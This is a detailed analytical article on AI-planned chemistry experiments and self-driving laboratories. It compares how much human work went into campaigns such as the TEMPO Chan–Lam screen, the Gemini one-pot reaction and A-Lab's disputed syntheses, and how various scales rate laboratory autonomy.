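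The laboratory could have run both rounds in about six days at 12,000 reactions a week, but the project took three months, from the first prompt on 4 March to sharing the results with outside experts on 4 June. Generating and reviewing proposals, testing the other three, checking the results by hand and writing the paper must have taken much of the remaining time.

### Checking the TEMPO result

In the second round, the average yield was 16.6% without an added oxidant and 25.2% with the best amount of TEMPO. The share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. OpenAI also reports improvements for 88% of the boronic acids (7 of 8) and 83% of the sulfonamides (10 of 12).

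The software estimated these yields from the LC-MS data by comparing each product's peak with the caffeine peak and correcting for a calculated value of how strongly the product absorbs light. Molecule.one keeps the details of this method confidential, and Byrski told R&D World that the company had no plan to release the raw data from the screen.

Outsiders therefore cannot check the individual yields. The comparison of yields with and without TEMPO is more reliable, because an error in a product's predicted absorption affects both equally. If the software overestimates one by a fifth, it overestimates the other by a fifth too, and their ratio stays the same. Such errors are more likely to affect the number of reactions with yields above 30%.

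Human chemists then tested 14 pairings by hand, with and without TEMPO, in amounts large enough to handle in ordinary glass vials. Adding TEMPO increased the amount of product in 11 of the 14 pairings and more than doubled it in eight. If TEMPO had no effect and each pairing were equally likely to give more or less product with it, 11 or more improvements would occur about 3% of the time.

The chemists ran these checks in two groups. They picked the first four pairs from those with relatively high yields with TEMPO in the screen, a choice that could have favoured the additive. On the other hand, they gave the mixtures without TEMPO four times as much copper, because those mixtures had worked best that way in the screen. Three of the four pairs improved:

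| Pair | Yield without TEMPO | Yield with TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33% |
| 2 | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 49% | 42% |
| 4 | 36% | 99% |

The chemists purified these products and confirmed their identity by nuclear magnetic resonance, which is much better evidence than the single masses in the ChemCrow paper. The second group covered ten boronic acids, nine of which had not been in the screen, and eight of the ten gave more product with TEMPO. The second group was a stronger test of whether the effect extends beyond the original plates, although Rzymkowski and colleagues report only peak ratios for it.

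The chemists ran 28 reactions by hand, without Maria. That is about 0.3% as many as the robot ran, but these reactions provide much of the evidence. One expert who commented for XYZ warned against superficial human analysis of AI results, because human analysis has not become any faster. Here the chemists checked a small sample properly, and they also found three pairs for which TEMPO did not help.

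OpenAI says that four outside chemists reviewed the preprint and judged the result novel. In the acknowledgements, Rzymkowski and colleagues thank four people for comments, probably the same four. They include Patrick Lam, after whom the reaction is partly named, Abigail Doyle, a co-author of the earlier sulfonamide study, and Tim Cernak of the University of Michigan. In a comment that OpenAI published, Cernak called the reaction "a powerful demonstration" of combining AI with large-scale screening. These chemists are well qualified to judge the chemistry, but they assessed a manuscript, so their approval is not evidence about who did the work in the laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that the result still needs independent replication.

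Byrski told R&D World that scientists wrote the prompts, made minor corrections to the procedures and gave the final go-ahead. In this account, GPT-5.4 proposed the topic and hypothesis, Maria planned, ran and analysed the experiments, and GPT-5.4 proposed the second round. Humans then validated the result by hand and wrote the manuscript.

That account is hard to reconcile with Byrski's statement to XYZ that the project succeeded "without a critical role for humans". OpenAI writes that human judgement "remained essential", which fits the evidence better because people redirected the search, picked the proposal, removed a solvent that could have spoiled the comparison and confirmed the result.

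### A new reaction in 31 days

In the second campaign, the software had a broader task. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, which draws on a TechCrunch report and quotes the preprint, Google and Molecule.one wanted to know whether AI could come up with a research idea of scientific or commercial value. They connected Google's Gemini 4 Argon model to Maria and gave the model limited guidance, much as a supervisor might guide a graduate student. For example, they suggested looking for valuable new reagents that make new kinds of reaction possible, and asked for a "one-pot" method, in which every step takes place in the same container.

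Within three days, the system produced a detailed plan to join two common building blocks by removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule. The carbon atoms on either side of the nitrogen then bond to each other. Many drugs contain the kind of structure this produces. Chemists call such precise changes to a molecule's framework "skeletal editing".

People set some limits on the topic but did not name the reaction, so the model had more freedom than GPT-5.4 had in the first campaign, where scientists named the class of reaction in advance. The accounts of the Google campaign do not give the number of ideas the model produced or the number people rejected, so it is unclear how much human selection was involved in choosing this idea.

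Maria then planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes. That figure is computing time and doesn't measure the staff's time. Chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots started two days later. During those two days, someone probably also had to obtain and dissolve the starting materials.

### The incompatible ingredients

The first round failed, and the published accounts of what happened next are unusually detailed. The following dates come from ITHome:

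| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October | The project started with broad instructions | Researchers |
| By 5 October | The system proposed the reaction and a detailed plan | Gemini and Maria |
| 12 October | The system planned 384 experiments | Maria |
| 12–14 October | The plan was adjusted | Chemists |
| 14 October | The first round started | Robotic laboratory |
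| About 20 October | The analysis found promising intermediates, but the nitrogen had not come out as planned | Maria |
| After the analysis | Tests on the products revealed two incompatible ingredients | Chemists |
| After the diagnosis | Some validation experiments were run | Chemists |
| Next round | New conditions worked in 37 of 96 attempts | Gemini and Maria planned; robots ran the reactions |
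| Last round | The one-pot method worked in 6 of 7 attempts | Robotic laboratory |
| 1 November | The researchers had their final results | Researchers and software |

The fault was that two of the starting ingredients reacted badly with each other, and nearly all 384 experiments contained both. The robots could have followed every instruction correctly and still produced the same failure. Tests like those of AutoLabs would have caught the problem only if the person writing the reference procedure had known about it.

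The AI did not notice the incompatibility beforehand, and the chemists missed it when they adjusted the plan, just as the expert engineer missed several errors in the AutoLabs procedures. So the failure is not evidence that the chemists were better than the software at planning, but it was the chemists who later found the cause.

Maria's analysis showed that the reaction had failed. Finding the reason was harder, partly because of how the experiments were designed. If almost every well contains the same two ingredients, comparing wells reveals very little about what would happen without them. The chemists got around this by running further tests on the products.

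One experiment in the first round had worked, and it did not contain the problem combination. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* also reports that one of the AI's proposed experiments succeeded without the problematic ingredient. A careful analyst, human or AI, could have taken this as a clue, but one success in 384 is weak evidence by itself because the well could have differed from the others in several ways. It is unclear from the accounts whether the chemists used this success to find the fault or only to confirm their explanation.

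This case also limits Jastrzębski's argument about the first campaign, that running thousands of reactions at once makes it practical to test unlikely ideas, which is how TEMPO came to be tested. A large screen does little to protect against a mistake that almost all its wells share. In the second campaign, one well with a different combination was more useful than hundreds that repeated the same mistake.

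After the diagnosis, the chemists ran some validation experiments themselves. They then returned planning to Gemini and Maria, with instructions to replace the problem ingredient and change other conditions. This was a substantial intervention because the chemists told the software what had gone wrong. The software still had to find conditions that worked, and it succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts (39%).

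The last round produced the intended change in six of seven one-pot reactions. With so few reactions, a method that worked half the time would still succeed in at least six about 6% of the time. The press accounts do not explain how the researchers chose the seven. If they came from combinations that had already worked, the result would also be weaker evidence about new combinations.

Software and chemists therefore shared the work of error recovery in this campaign. Software detected the failure, chemists diagnosed it and decided what had to change, and software designed the next experiments. Diagnosis was probably the most important part, because without it the software might have kept varying temperatures and solvents while leaving both ingredients in place.

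The episode does not prove that Gemini could not find the cause. Neither ITHome nor UA.News reports whether anyone gave the model time to try, or whether it could request the tests the chemists used. A fair comparison would give chemists and the model the same failed plates and the same access to instruments, then record how long each took.

The researchers also reported that the AI sometimes misread the papers it cited and attributed things to them that they did not contain. Such an error could be as damaging as an incompatible ingredient, and it might not show up until after the robots had run the experiments. The researchers thought that more computing power could solve some of the problems, but that the agents themselves also needed improvement.

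The chemistry from the campaign looks useful. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The method also uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative. Nobody has yet shown how well the method works on an industrial scale.

Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* summarises the campaign by stating that Gemini 4 and Maria "conceived and validated" the process in 31 days. "Conceived" is reasonable because the researchers gave so little guidance, but "validated" leaves out the chemists who found the fault and ran part of the validation.

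### A comparison from biochemistry

Before the TEMPO campaign, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 with another automated laboratory to improve cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the machinery of cells but no living cells. This is biochemistry, so it is only loosely comparable with the Maria campaigns.

The system tested more than 36,000 different mixtures in two months, or about 600 a day, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. It cut the cost of producing the protein by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. Jewett, an outside researcher, called the result "a pretty big deal".

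The Ginkgo campaign ran more than three times as many experiments as the TEMPO campaign, but its task was narrower. People wanted a cheaper way to make a protein, and the AI searched for a better recipe, whereas GPT-5.4 and Gemini also had to find a problem worth working on. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Ginkgo's robots do the experiments in its Boston laboratory while human scientists oversee them. The number of mixtures does not show how much oversight there was, just as the 10,080 Chan–Lam reactions do not show how long people spent preparing solutions.

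### How the human share has changed since 2023

The table covers the two Maria campaigns.

| Stage | TEMPO campaign with OpenAI | One-pot campaign with Google |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | People chose the reaction class, steered the search and picked the proposal; GPT-5.4 proposed the topic, the additive and the second round; Maria wrote the detailed plans and people corrected them | People gave broad guidance and asked for a one-pot method; Gemini and Maria proposed the reaction and planned the experiments; chemists adjusted the first plan |
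| Reagent preparation | People helped, before the runs; how much they did is not reported | Not reported; probably people |
| Instrument setup | Not reported; people may have loaded the robots and moved the plates | Not reported |
| Error recovery | Chemists removed DMSO from the plan before the run; physical faults not reported | Maria detected the failed reaction; chemists found the cause; Gemini and Maria planned new conditions |
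| Result checking | Maria and GPT-5.4 analysed the screen; chemists tested 14 pairings by hand, most of them with boronic acids that were not in the screen | Maria analysed the screen; chemists tested the products and ran some validation experiments |

The largest change since 2023 is in planning. Coscientist and ChemCrow started from a reaction or a compound that people requested. In the Maria campaigns, the models proposed the topic within broad limits and used laboratory results to plan another round. Neither 2023 system had shown that it could do this with physical reactions.

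Human approval changed much less. ChemCrow prompted the user for permission once, before launching a synthesis. People reviewed the TEMPO proposal at the end of each phase, then chose among the finalists, checked the experimental plan and gave a final go-ahead. Part of the apparent increase in human involvement since 2023 is probably due to differences in reporting, since a chemist also oversaw Coscientist's experiments. A longer project also gives people more points at which to step in.

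People also still did the diagnosis and final validation. Boiko identified Coscientist's products in 2023, and chemists confirmed the TEMPO result by hand in 2026. Software now does far more of the routine analysis, since no chemist could carefully read 10,080 chromatograms in the time available. Chemists now check a small number of important samples and any results that the software cannot explain.

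Physical preparation is the hardest part to compare because accounts from both periods describe it in so little detail. Molecule.one has automated much more dosing and measurement than the Coscientist team did, and it uses each stock solution in hundreds of reactions. Byrski told TechCrunch that ordinary laboratories are designed around people, so automating one step tends to create a bottleneck at the next. Molecule.one therefore developed the hardware and the AI together. It spent about four years building the laboratory and its software before the first campaign, which means that much of the human work behind these month-scale campaigns was done long before they began.

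## Interruptions, repairs and result checks in self-driving laboratories

Accounts of language-model chemistry rarely mention blocked needles, refills or restarts, but some self-driving laboratories have published records of such interruptions, covering thousands of samples. Most of these laboratories run on optimisers or other specialised software instead of language models. Their records are still relevant because a dropped vial stops a run no matter which program chose the experiment.

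### Eight days with Liverpool's mobile robot

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm on a wheeled base that drove between eight stations in a laboratory at the University of Liverpool. The researchers wanted mixtures that produce more hydrogen from water under light. The robot carried vials to machines that weighed solids, added liquids, sealed the caps, shone light on the mixtures and measured the hydrogen. A Bayesian optimiser then chose new mixtures by varying ten quantities. In eight days the system did 688 experiments and found mixtures six times as active as the first ones. The robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours, according to Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*.

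Burger and colleagues write in their supplement that, after half a day of setup, the experiment "runs independently, 24/7, without any user input". This fairly describes how the system chose the experiments and moved the vials. It does not cover supplies or faults, which they describe elsewhere in the supplement.

The stations that supplied empty vials had room for 39 racks of 16, or 624 vials. The run needed 688, so someone almost certainly brought in more during the eight days. An operator was responsible for loading new vials and removing finished racks, and the software texted the operator when vials, chemicals or storage space ran low.

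The published fault log covers months of work in 2019 similar to the eight-day run, but does not list that run separately. During 50 days of operation in April and May, the system processed 3,180 samples and was in error for about 54 hours, or 4.5% of the time. Liquid dispensing and capping accounted for 60% of the error time, and the mobile robot for 17%.

By July the error rate had fallen to about one per 200 samples. The system could process roughly 100 samples a day, so an operator could expect a fault every two days. If faults occur independently at that rate, the chance that a run of 688 samples has none is:

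0.995⁶⁸⁸ ≈ 0.03

Burger and colleagues thought further work could reduce the error rate to 0.2%, which would raise the chance of a fault-free eight-day run to about 25%. Their actual run had a higher error rate, so it probably had at least one fault. Better software and positioning helped lower the error rate, but so did extra human work, such as stricter checks for malformed vials before loading.

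Eight cameras filmed the stations day and night. After a fault, an operator could look at the footage, judge whether it was safe to continue, and often restart the system remotely. Other faults required a visit. Burger and colleagues do not report how many faults there were of each kind.

They also estimate that the robot is 500 to 1,000 times faster than manual work, measured by the researcher's time. A chemist who does two experiments a day needs 500 days for 1,000 experiments, while the robot needs half a day of setup. This comparison leaves out the time people spent restocking and clearing faults. It also leaves out making the polymer catalyst, which took two days of heating and three days of solvent extraction, though a chemist working by hand would need the catalyst too. Even if the omitted work took five full days, the robot would still reduce the researcher's time about 90-fold.

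Checking the results was fairly easy because the instrument measured one known gas. Each batch included two control vials with a fixed recipe, which would reveal drift in the equipment. The researchers later tested the best mixture by hand under a lamp that imitates sunlight. It was 5.6 times as active as the control, close to the 6.3 times the robot had found.

### Two robots and unexpected products

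In organic synthesis, a reaction can produce an unexpected product. In 2024 the Liverpool group reported a system in which two mobile robots carried samples between a synthesis machine, an LC-MS instrument and a nuclear magnetic resonance instrument. Chemistry World reported that the software used both kinds of measurement to decide whether a reaction had worked, and then whether to repeat it, scale it up or modify it. Andrew Cooper, who led the group, said it is quite easy to get false positives and false negatives when using only one method.

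Cooper said some of the decision rules were deliberately kept simple to make them robust. They can test for an expected product but are much less useful when something else forms. People still had to identify the products when molecules unexpectedly closed into rings. David Leigh, a chemist at the University of Manchester who was not involved, doubted that robots and AI would soon recognise when an unexpected observation mattered more than the intended one. Leigh was commenting on the systems of 2024, and current language models could probably do more with the same measurements.

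The robots used ordinary instruments, which students could also use when the robots did not need them. "Autonomous" here meant that nobody had to carry the samples or make the routine decisions.

### How A-Lab judged its own products

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders by mixing and heating other powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that A-Lab did 353 experiments in 17 days. Some of its models were trained on the text of published syntheses, but they only suggested ingredients and temperatures. No language model ran the laboratory as an agent.

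For each target compound, A-Lab went through a cycle:

1. Software proposed up to five recipes, based mainly on known recipes for similar compounds.
2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction.
3. Software estimated how much of the product was the target.
4. If the share was above 50%, A-Lab stopped working on that target. Otherwise another program proposed a new recipe, until it ran out of options.

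A crystal scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged. X-ray diffraction records this scattering as a pattern of peaks that can identify the crystal. A powder containing three kinds of crystal gives three overlapping patterns, which makes each crystal harder to identify.

A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so it used patterns calculated from predicted structures. For each target, the researchers trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known crystals that share its elements. The software ran 100 versions of the network, each with half the connections switched off at random. Its answer was the crystal that the most versions predicted, and its confidence was the share of versions that predicted that crystal.

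A second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement. In this method, a person or program calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture should give, then adjusts properties such as the spacing of the atoms and the proportion of each crystal until the calculated pattern is close to the measured one. With enough properties to adjust, a wrong structure can also fit well.

Szymanski and colleagues report in their supplement that they trained the refinement program on only eight patterns of a single compound. They then tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, and it recovered the proportions reasonably well. The 57 targets, by contrast, contained 33 different elements, and many of the samples had prominent by-products.

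The X-ray analysis also guided the next experiment. In the search for CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first four recipes gave glassy products, so the software tried the same ingredients at a lower temperature. The X-ray patterns then showed two phosphates that would release little energy by reacting further. The software switched to ingredients that reacted through a different intermediate and made a product that was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉, without needing a person to redesign the recipe. But if it had misidentified the phosphates, it could have abandoned a good route or pursued a bad one.

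This kind of redesign produced only six of the 36 targets that Szymanski and colleagues now count as made. The first, literature-based recipes produced the other 30.

### What people did around the 17-day run

Before the run started, the researchers chose 57 target compounds whose ingredients they could readily get. They picked these from 146 compounds that should be stable in air, which software had selected from a large database. They also loaded the vials, crucibles, grinding balls and bottles of powder.

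People had to refill or replace the powders as needed and clean the X-ray sample holders when the clean ones ran out, which they could do without stopping the laboratory. Szymanski and colleagues describe the intervention as "minimal", which seems reasonable for 353 experiments, but they do not report the hours people spent.

Their supplement has a longer record of faults, covering 2,455 samples over a year and a half. The average fault rate was 3.9%, and 89% of the faults were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. A fault paused the task until a person could intervene, while the other stations kept running. For most faults, the software gave the person step-by-step instructions. Twelve samples (about 0.5%) were lost to broken crucibles, which a person had to remove.

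Szymanski and colleagues do not make clear whether the 3.9% applies to each sample or to each of the five tasks a sample goes through. If that average applies to each sample, 353 samples would bring about 14 stoppages, or nearly one a day. If it applies to each task, they would bring about 69, or four a day. The rate generally fell over time, so the figure for the 17 days could have been higher or lower than the average. The 3.9% is not directly comparable with Liverpool's 0.5%, because the two groups may have counted faults differently.

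People also worked on the chemistry afterwards. Slow reactions had blocked 11 of the targets, and A-Lab's software could not choose the usual remedies, such as regrinding a powder and heating it again. The researchers heated six of the mixtures to higher temperatures, and reground and reheated the other five. Each method produced one more target. The software could not do this kind of error recovery, so people did it, as they had when chemists found the incompatible ingredients in the second Maria campaign.

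### The dispute over the products

In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab had made 41 new materials from 58 targets. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticised the analysis on social media. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024). They examined the 41 materials and two more that people had obtained by extra heating and grinding, and concluded that none of the 43 was new.

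They objected to how the products were identified and how a new material was defined, not to the robotics. They called it impressive that a laboratory could make and measure materials in a full cycle without human intervention.

One objection was that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable. Leeman and colleagues found some very poor fits, and other patterns that known compounds explained better than the target did. They argue that a test for a new material has to look for evidence against it. A chemist who mixes X, Y and Z hoping to make XYZ should first check whether XY, XZ, YZ or the unreacted ingredients could explain the pattern. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the refinement was at a "completely novice human level".

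The larger problem was disorder. In real crystals, two similar elements often share the same positions at random, but A-Lab's targets came from a database that gives each element its own positions. One target, Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, had magnesium and nickel in separate positions. Szymanski and colleagues' own list of earlier work includes a 1995 report of a compound with the same composition in which the two metals were fully mixed. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds of this kind.

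X-ray diffraction sometimes cannot distinguish an ordered crystal, in which two elements occupy separate positions, from a disordered one, in which they share positions. Ordering can add peaks or change their heights, but the effect may be too small to see if the two ions have similar numbers of electrons. A-Lab's software also had no earlier experimental reports of its targets, so the structures it could choose from probably did not include a known disordered version. The ordered target may have been the closest match available.

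Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023 with additional data and argued that they confirmed the syntheses. Ceder accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but wrote that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". This is a good defence of studying the software's performance, but it does not help readers who want to know which materials A-Lab made. For them, a wrong identification is an error whether a person or a program made it.

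### Why the count is now 36 of 57

The count of 36 of 57 has replaced 41 of 58. In *Author Correction*, which Nature published in 2026, Szymanski and colleagues explain two changes. They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. That left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. They then re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40. The other four were inconclusive, because known compounds could give similar patterns:

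- successes: 41 − 1 − 4 = 36
- targets: 58 − 1 = 57

The success rate fell from 71% (41 of 58 targets) to 63% (36 of 57). The results for four compounds were inconclusive, so A-Lab may have made as many as 40 of its targets. ITHome's December 2026 report gives the corrected figures, but a one-sentence summary in PubMed Central's copy of the corrected paper still gives 41 of 58.

The correction also withdraws the suggestion that the materials were new to science, which the critics were largely right to dispute. Szymanski and colleagues write that they had meant new to the prediction platform. They changed "novel materials" to "inorganic materials" in the title and now state that the same or closely related compositions had been reported earlier for many of the targets.

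The disagreement over what A-Lab made is harder to resolve. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered product as a success if it has the same crystal structure and overall composition as the target. They can therefore count a known disordered compound as a successful synthesis, while Leeman and colleagues would not count it as a new material. This explains much of why the first group reports 36 successes and the second reports no discoveries.

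It does not explain the cases where Leeman and colleagues thought that known compounds fitted the pattern better. In the new analysis, the researchers checked whether any known compound could account for the peaks, and report that in all 36 cases they got a satisfactory fit only by including the target. Reviewers assessed this work after publication, which makes it considerably stronger than the original automated analysis, but it still relies on the same X-ray data. Leeman and colleagues point out that journals and chemical societies often ask for a separate measurement of a new material's composition. Such measurements would be better evidence for the disputed compounds.

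Szymanski and colleagues also count a target as made if it is present, even if the sample is impure. They attribute many of the by-products to incomplete reactions, so a chemist who wanted to measure the properties of one of these materials might have to make it again with longer heating.

The correction shows that A-Lab's software was right about at least 90% of its 40 reported successes, by the researchers' own standard. But nobody could tell from the software's reports alone which four were doubtful. Experts had to find them through manual refinement, and the corrected count appeared more than two years after the 17-day run. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, treats A-Lab's record as support for automated synthesis guided by diffraction, but relies on the correction for what A-Lab made and whether it was new.

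People may also have helped with the analysis earlier. Szymanski and colleagues write that someone analysed a pattern by hand whenever the automated refinement gave a poor fit. The later re-examination did not affect A-Lab's decisions, but their paper is less clear about whether this earlier analysis did. If it happened during the run and changed which recipe came next, it was an intervention. If it happened afterwards, the loop was closed but its conclusions were not yet reliable.

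Newer software is meant to fix some of these problems. *Dara* (2025) describes a program that considers several explanations of the same X-ray pattern, which is closer to the test Leeman and colleagues recommend. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World in 2024 that AI systems would need training on crystals in which elements share positions. Until then, Latturner said, a knowledgeable person would have to determine what a laboratory had made.

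### Repairing a robot from a distance

Liverpool's operators could restart a stalled system from home but could not pick up a fallen vial. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, most of them at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested a way to do this remotely. A person watched video from a camera on a robot arm and steered the arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that can be pushed, pulled and twisted. The researchers place A-Lab at the fourth of five levels of autonomy and expect such laboratories to keep needing human help with faults.

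Six people with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts to repair three staged faults:

| Fault | What the person had to do | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer stopped halfway | Move a vial from one holder to another | 28 |
| A vial holder was missing at the start | Find the holder and put it in position | 30 |
| The robot dropped a vial | Tilt the arm, pick up the fallen vial and deliver it to a holder | 28 |

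Wu and colleagues compared two ways of using the mouse. In one, the knob controlled every movement of the arm. In the other, separate keys controlled two of the rotations, which made it harder to tilt the arm by accident. For the stopped transfer, the success rate was 71% with the knob alone (10 of 14 attempts) and 86% with the keys (12 of 14). The keys also raised the success rate by 6 percentage points for the missing holder and 22 for the dropped vial, or about one and three extra successes. The improvement in all three tasks is encouraging, but there were too few attempts to estimate recovery rates precisely.

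The repairs were 25.6 seconds faster on average with the keys. This is the difference between the two ways of using the mouse. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much time remote repair saves compared with walking to the laboratory. It could save hours if a fault occurs at night and the operator lives far away, or no time if a technician is in the next room.

Even with the better controls, about one attempt in seven at the stopped transfer failed. An attempt counted as a failure if, for example, the arm hit something, reached too far or triggered its force protection. In a working laboratory, a collision could turn a small fault into a damaged instrument. Practice probably helps a great deal. In a separate test, eight people had to line up the camera with a marker. Fewer than half of the attempts in the first two rounds succeeded, but everyone succeeded in the sixth.

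The researchers also used the arm to clean up a simulated chemical spill, sort glassware and throw away waste. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate. In all these tests, a person found the fault, planned the repair and controlled the arm. Remote repair can keep people out of the laboratory, which is especially useful around hazardous materials, but it is still human intervention.

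### What "unattended" meant

AutoDNA, a molecular-biology laboratory from Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2026), ran for about 200 hours, slightly longer than Liverpool's eight days, while people restocked its supplies and emptied its bins. These tasks take little scientific judgement and could be quick, but the run would presumably have stopped without them. The 200 hours are therefore evidence of how long the laboratory could work with regular servicing rather than alone.

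The long runs and the remote-repair tests each left out people in a different sense:

| Record | What happened without people | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Liverpool, 2020 | Software chose the mixtures; the robot moved and measured the samples for eight days | Almost certainly restocked vials; watched by camera and restarted the system after faults |
| Liverpool, 2024 | Robots moved the samples; software made the routine decisions | Identified unexpected products; shared the instruments |
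| A-Lab | Software chose and revised recipes; robots made and measured the powders for 17 days | Cleaned holders, refilled powders and cleared faults as needed; later re-examined the results |
| AutoDNA | The laboratory ran for about 200 hours | Restocked supplies and emptied bins |
| Remote-repair tests | Nobody had to touch the equipment during a repair | Found the fault and steered every movement |

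Staff can plan a refill for Monday morning and leave the laboratory empty all weekend. But a fault can happen at any time, so a laboratory that must keep running needs someone on call, even if that person has nothing to do on most nights. Counting only the minutes of human work would make such a laboratory look almost unassisted. It would be useful to report the longest time between interventions as well, provided that the laboratory also reports how many runs ended earlier.

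## Scales and measures of autonomy

Researchers often rate a laboratory's autonomy by level. Many of the scales borrow from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for driverless cars, which ranks cars by how much of the driving they do and when a person has to take over. The comparison is awkward because a laboratory has several jobs to do, and designers of laboratory scales have weighted those jobs differently.

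### What moves a system up a level

Tobias and Wahab describe five levels of autonomy. A liquid handler that helps with set tasks is at level 1, and a system that takes over at least one intellectual task, such as planning a workflow, is at level 2. At level 3, the system uses the results of one cycle to design the next and needs people only when something unusual happens. At level 4, it also revises the hypotheses people gave it. At level 5, people set only a broad research goal, but they still restock and maintain the equipment, so even "full autonomy" can involve a good deal of manual work. In July 2025, Tobias and Wahab wrote that no system had reached level 5.

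Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, proposes a scale from 0 to 5 for large shared facilities, where visiting scientists get two to four days with an X-ray or neutron beam. The scale ranks systems by how much of the thinking they take over from people, not by how much of the equipment moves by itself. A level 1 system follows a script, and a level 2 system reacts to a simple signal such as brightness. A level 3 system interprets complex data fast enough to change the measurement while the event being measured is still happening. In Le Houx's example, a crack grows at 1 micrometre per second and the instrument can resolve details of 0.1 micrometres, so the crack grows by the smallest detectable amount every 0.1 seconds. The system should respond at least ten times faster than that, within 10 milliseconds. At level 4 the system plans a whole campaign but a person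 can veto its plans, and at level 5 it works without human intervention.

In *Molecular LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify agents by the feedback loop they can complete reliably without a mandatory human decision. L1 agents give advice or follow a fixed workflow. L2 agents change their scientific decisions in response to computed results. L3 agents design and run a physical experiment and use its feedback. L4 agents choose their own research questions as evidence accumulates. Li and colleagues found no system at L4.

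*Position* (2025) has four levels of autonomy, based mainly on what the software can perceive, reason about and learn. People do less at higher levels because the system is more capable, but their share of the work does not define the level.

| Scale | Levels | What moves a system up | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobias and Wahab | 1–5 | Taking over more of the scientific method | People set broad goals and look after the equipment |
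| Le Houx | 0–5 | Interpreting richer data, then planning with less human authority | System forms and tests hypotheses without human intervention |
| Li and colleagues | 1–4 | Completing a wider feedback loop with no mandatory human decision | Agent sets and revises its research agenda |
| *Position* | 0–3 | Better perception, reasoning and learning | Laboratory keeps learning and improves itself |

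Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, use named rather than numbered levels, based on what a person has to do between the robot and the software. In a "piecewise" system, a person carries the results to the software and the next conditions back to the robot. In a "semi-closed-loop" system, the robot and software communicate directly, but a person still has to take measurements or reset equipment. A "closed-loop" system needs neither kind of help, and a "self-motivated" system would also choose its own goals. The iodination project on IBM's RoboRXN falls between piecewise and semi-closed-loop, because an operator loaded every reactor and typed in the peak areas.

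### Why A-Lab is at both level 4 and level 5

Wu and colleagues put A-Lab at level 4 of 5, as do Tobias and Wahab. Le Houx puts it at level 5 and writes that its scientific loop ran "entirely independent of human supervision".

The scales differ mainly in whether a system at the top level must choose what to investigate. Tobias and Wahab also present a version of their scale that rates software and hardware separately. This version explicitly requires a computer at level 5 to set the search space as well as select the experiments. Szymanski and colleagues state that researchers proposed A-Lab's 57 targets, so A-Lab cannot rate above level 4 on this scale, however well it chooses and runs recipes.

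On Le Houx's scale, the step from level 4 to level 5 depends more on whether a person keeps authority over the plan. A-Lab's software chose its next recipe by itself, which goes beyond level 4. Level 5 also requires the system to form hypotheses. A-Lab meets this requirement if a recipe for a given compound counts as a hypothesis, but not if forming a hypothesis has to include deciding which compound is worth making.

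Tobias and Wahab allow restocking at level 5, so it does not explain the disagreement. Le Houx's description is still too strong, because people at A-Lab had to refill powders and clear faults. Le Houx mentions A-Lab only as an example of a level that would be too risky for shared facilities, and so may have given the rating less thought than the rest of the scale.

Sources also define "self-driving laboratory" differently. Le Houx uses it as another name for level 5, while Tobias and Wahab consider a laboratory self-driving at level 3. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* classifies systems by function rather than level, and uses the term for a laboratory that selects, runs and analyses experiments within a defined domain. A-Lab fits that description whatever its level.

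Tobias and Wahab put Liverpool's mobile robot at level 3, but *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry*, a 2025 review, puts it at the fourth of five levels. That level covers systems that automate whole workflows, including setup and adapting to unusual conditions. The Liverpool researchers spent half a day on setup, and people dealt with the faults, so the review's third level, at which people step in when something unexpected happens, seems a better fit.

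Approval gates can affect a rating even more. Li and colleagues rate Coscientist at L3 but AutoLabs at L2, because a person must verify AutoLabs' instructions before the robot runs them. By the same rule, the TEMPO campaign would probably be at L2 because scientists gave the final go-ahead, even though it involved more machine planning than the Coscientist experiments.

Coscientist's L3 rating is also debatable. Li and colleagues cite the agent's correction of its heater-shaker code. But the mistake was a wrong command name, and they write elsewhere that repairing only syntax is not enough even for L2. Their other evidence is the colour task, in which the agent interpreted a measurement after receiving a hint about how to do so.

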